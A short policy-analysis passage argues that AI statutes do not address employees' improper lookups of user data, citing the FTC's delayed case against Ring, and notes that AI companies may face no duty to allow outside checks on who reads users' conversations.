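Lawmakers wrote the new AI statutes with other dangers in mind, and a company can comply with all of them without ever counting improper lookups of user data. Misuse of user data falls under consumer protection and privacy law, which the FTC used to sue Ring. Those laws apply to far more companies and far smaller harms than the AI statutes do. But the FTC sued Ring more than five years after the worst of the spying, and the yearly certificates and outside assessments began only with the settlement. An AI company that has never faced such a case may have no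 legal duty to let an outsider check who reads its users' conversations.
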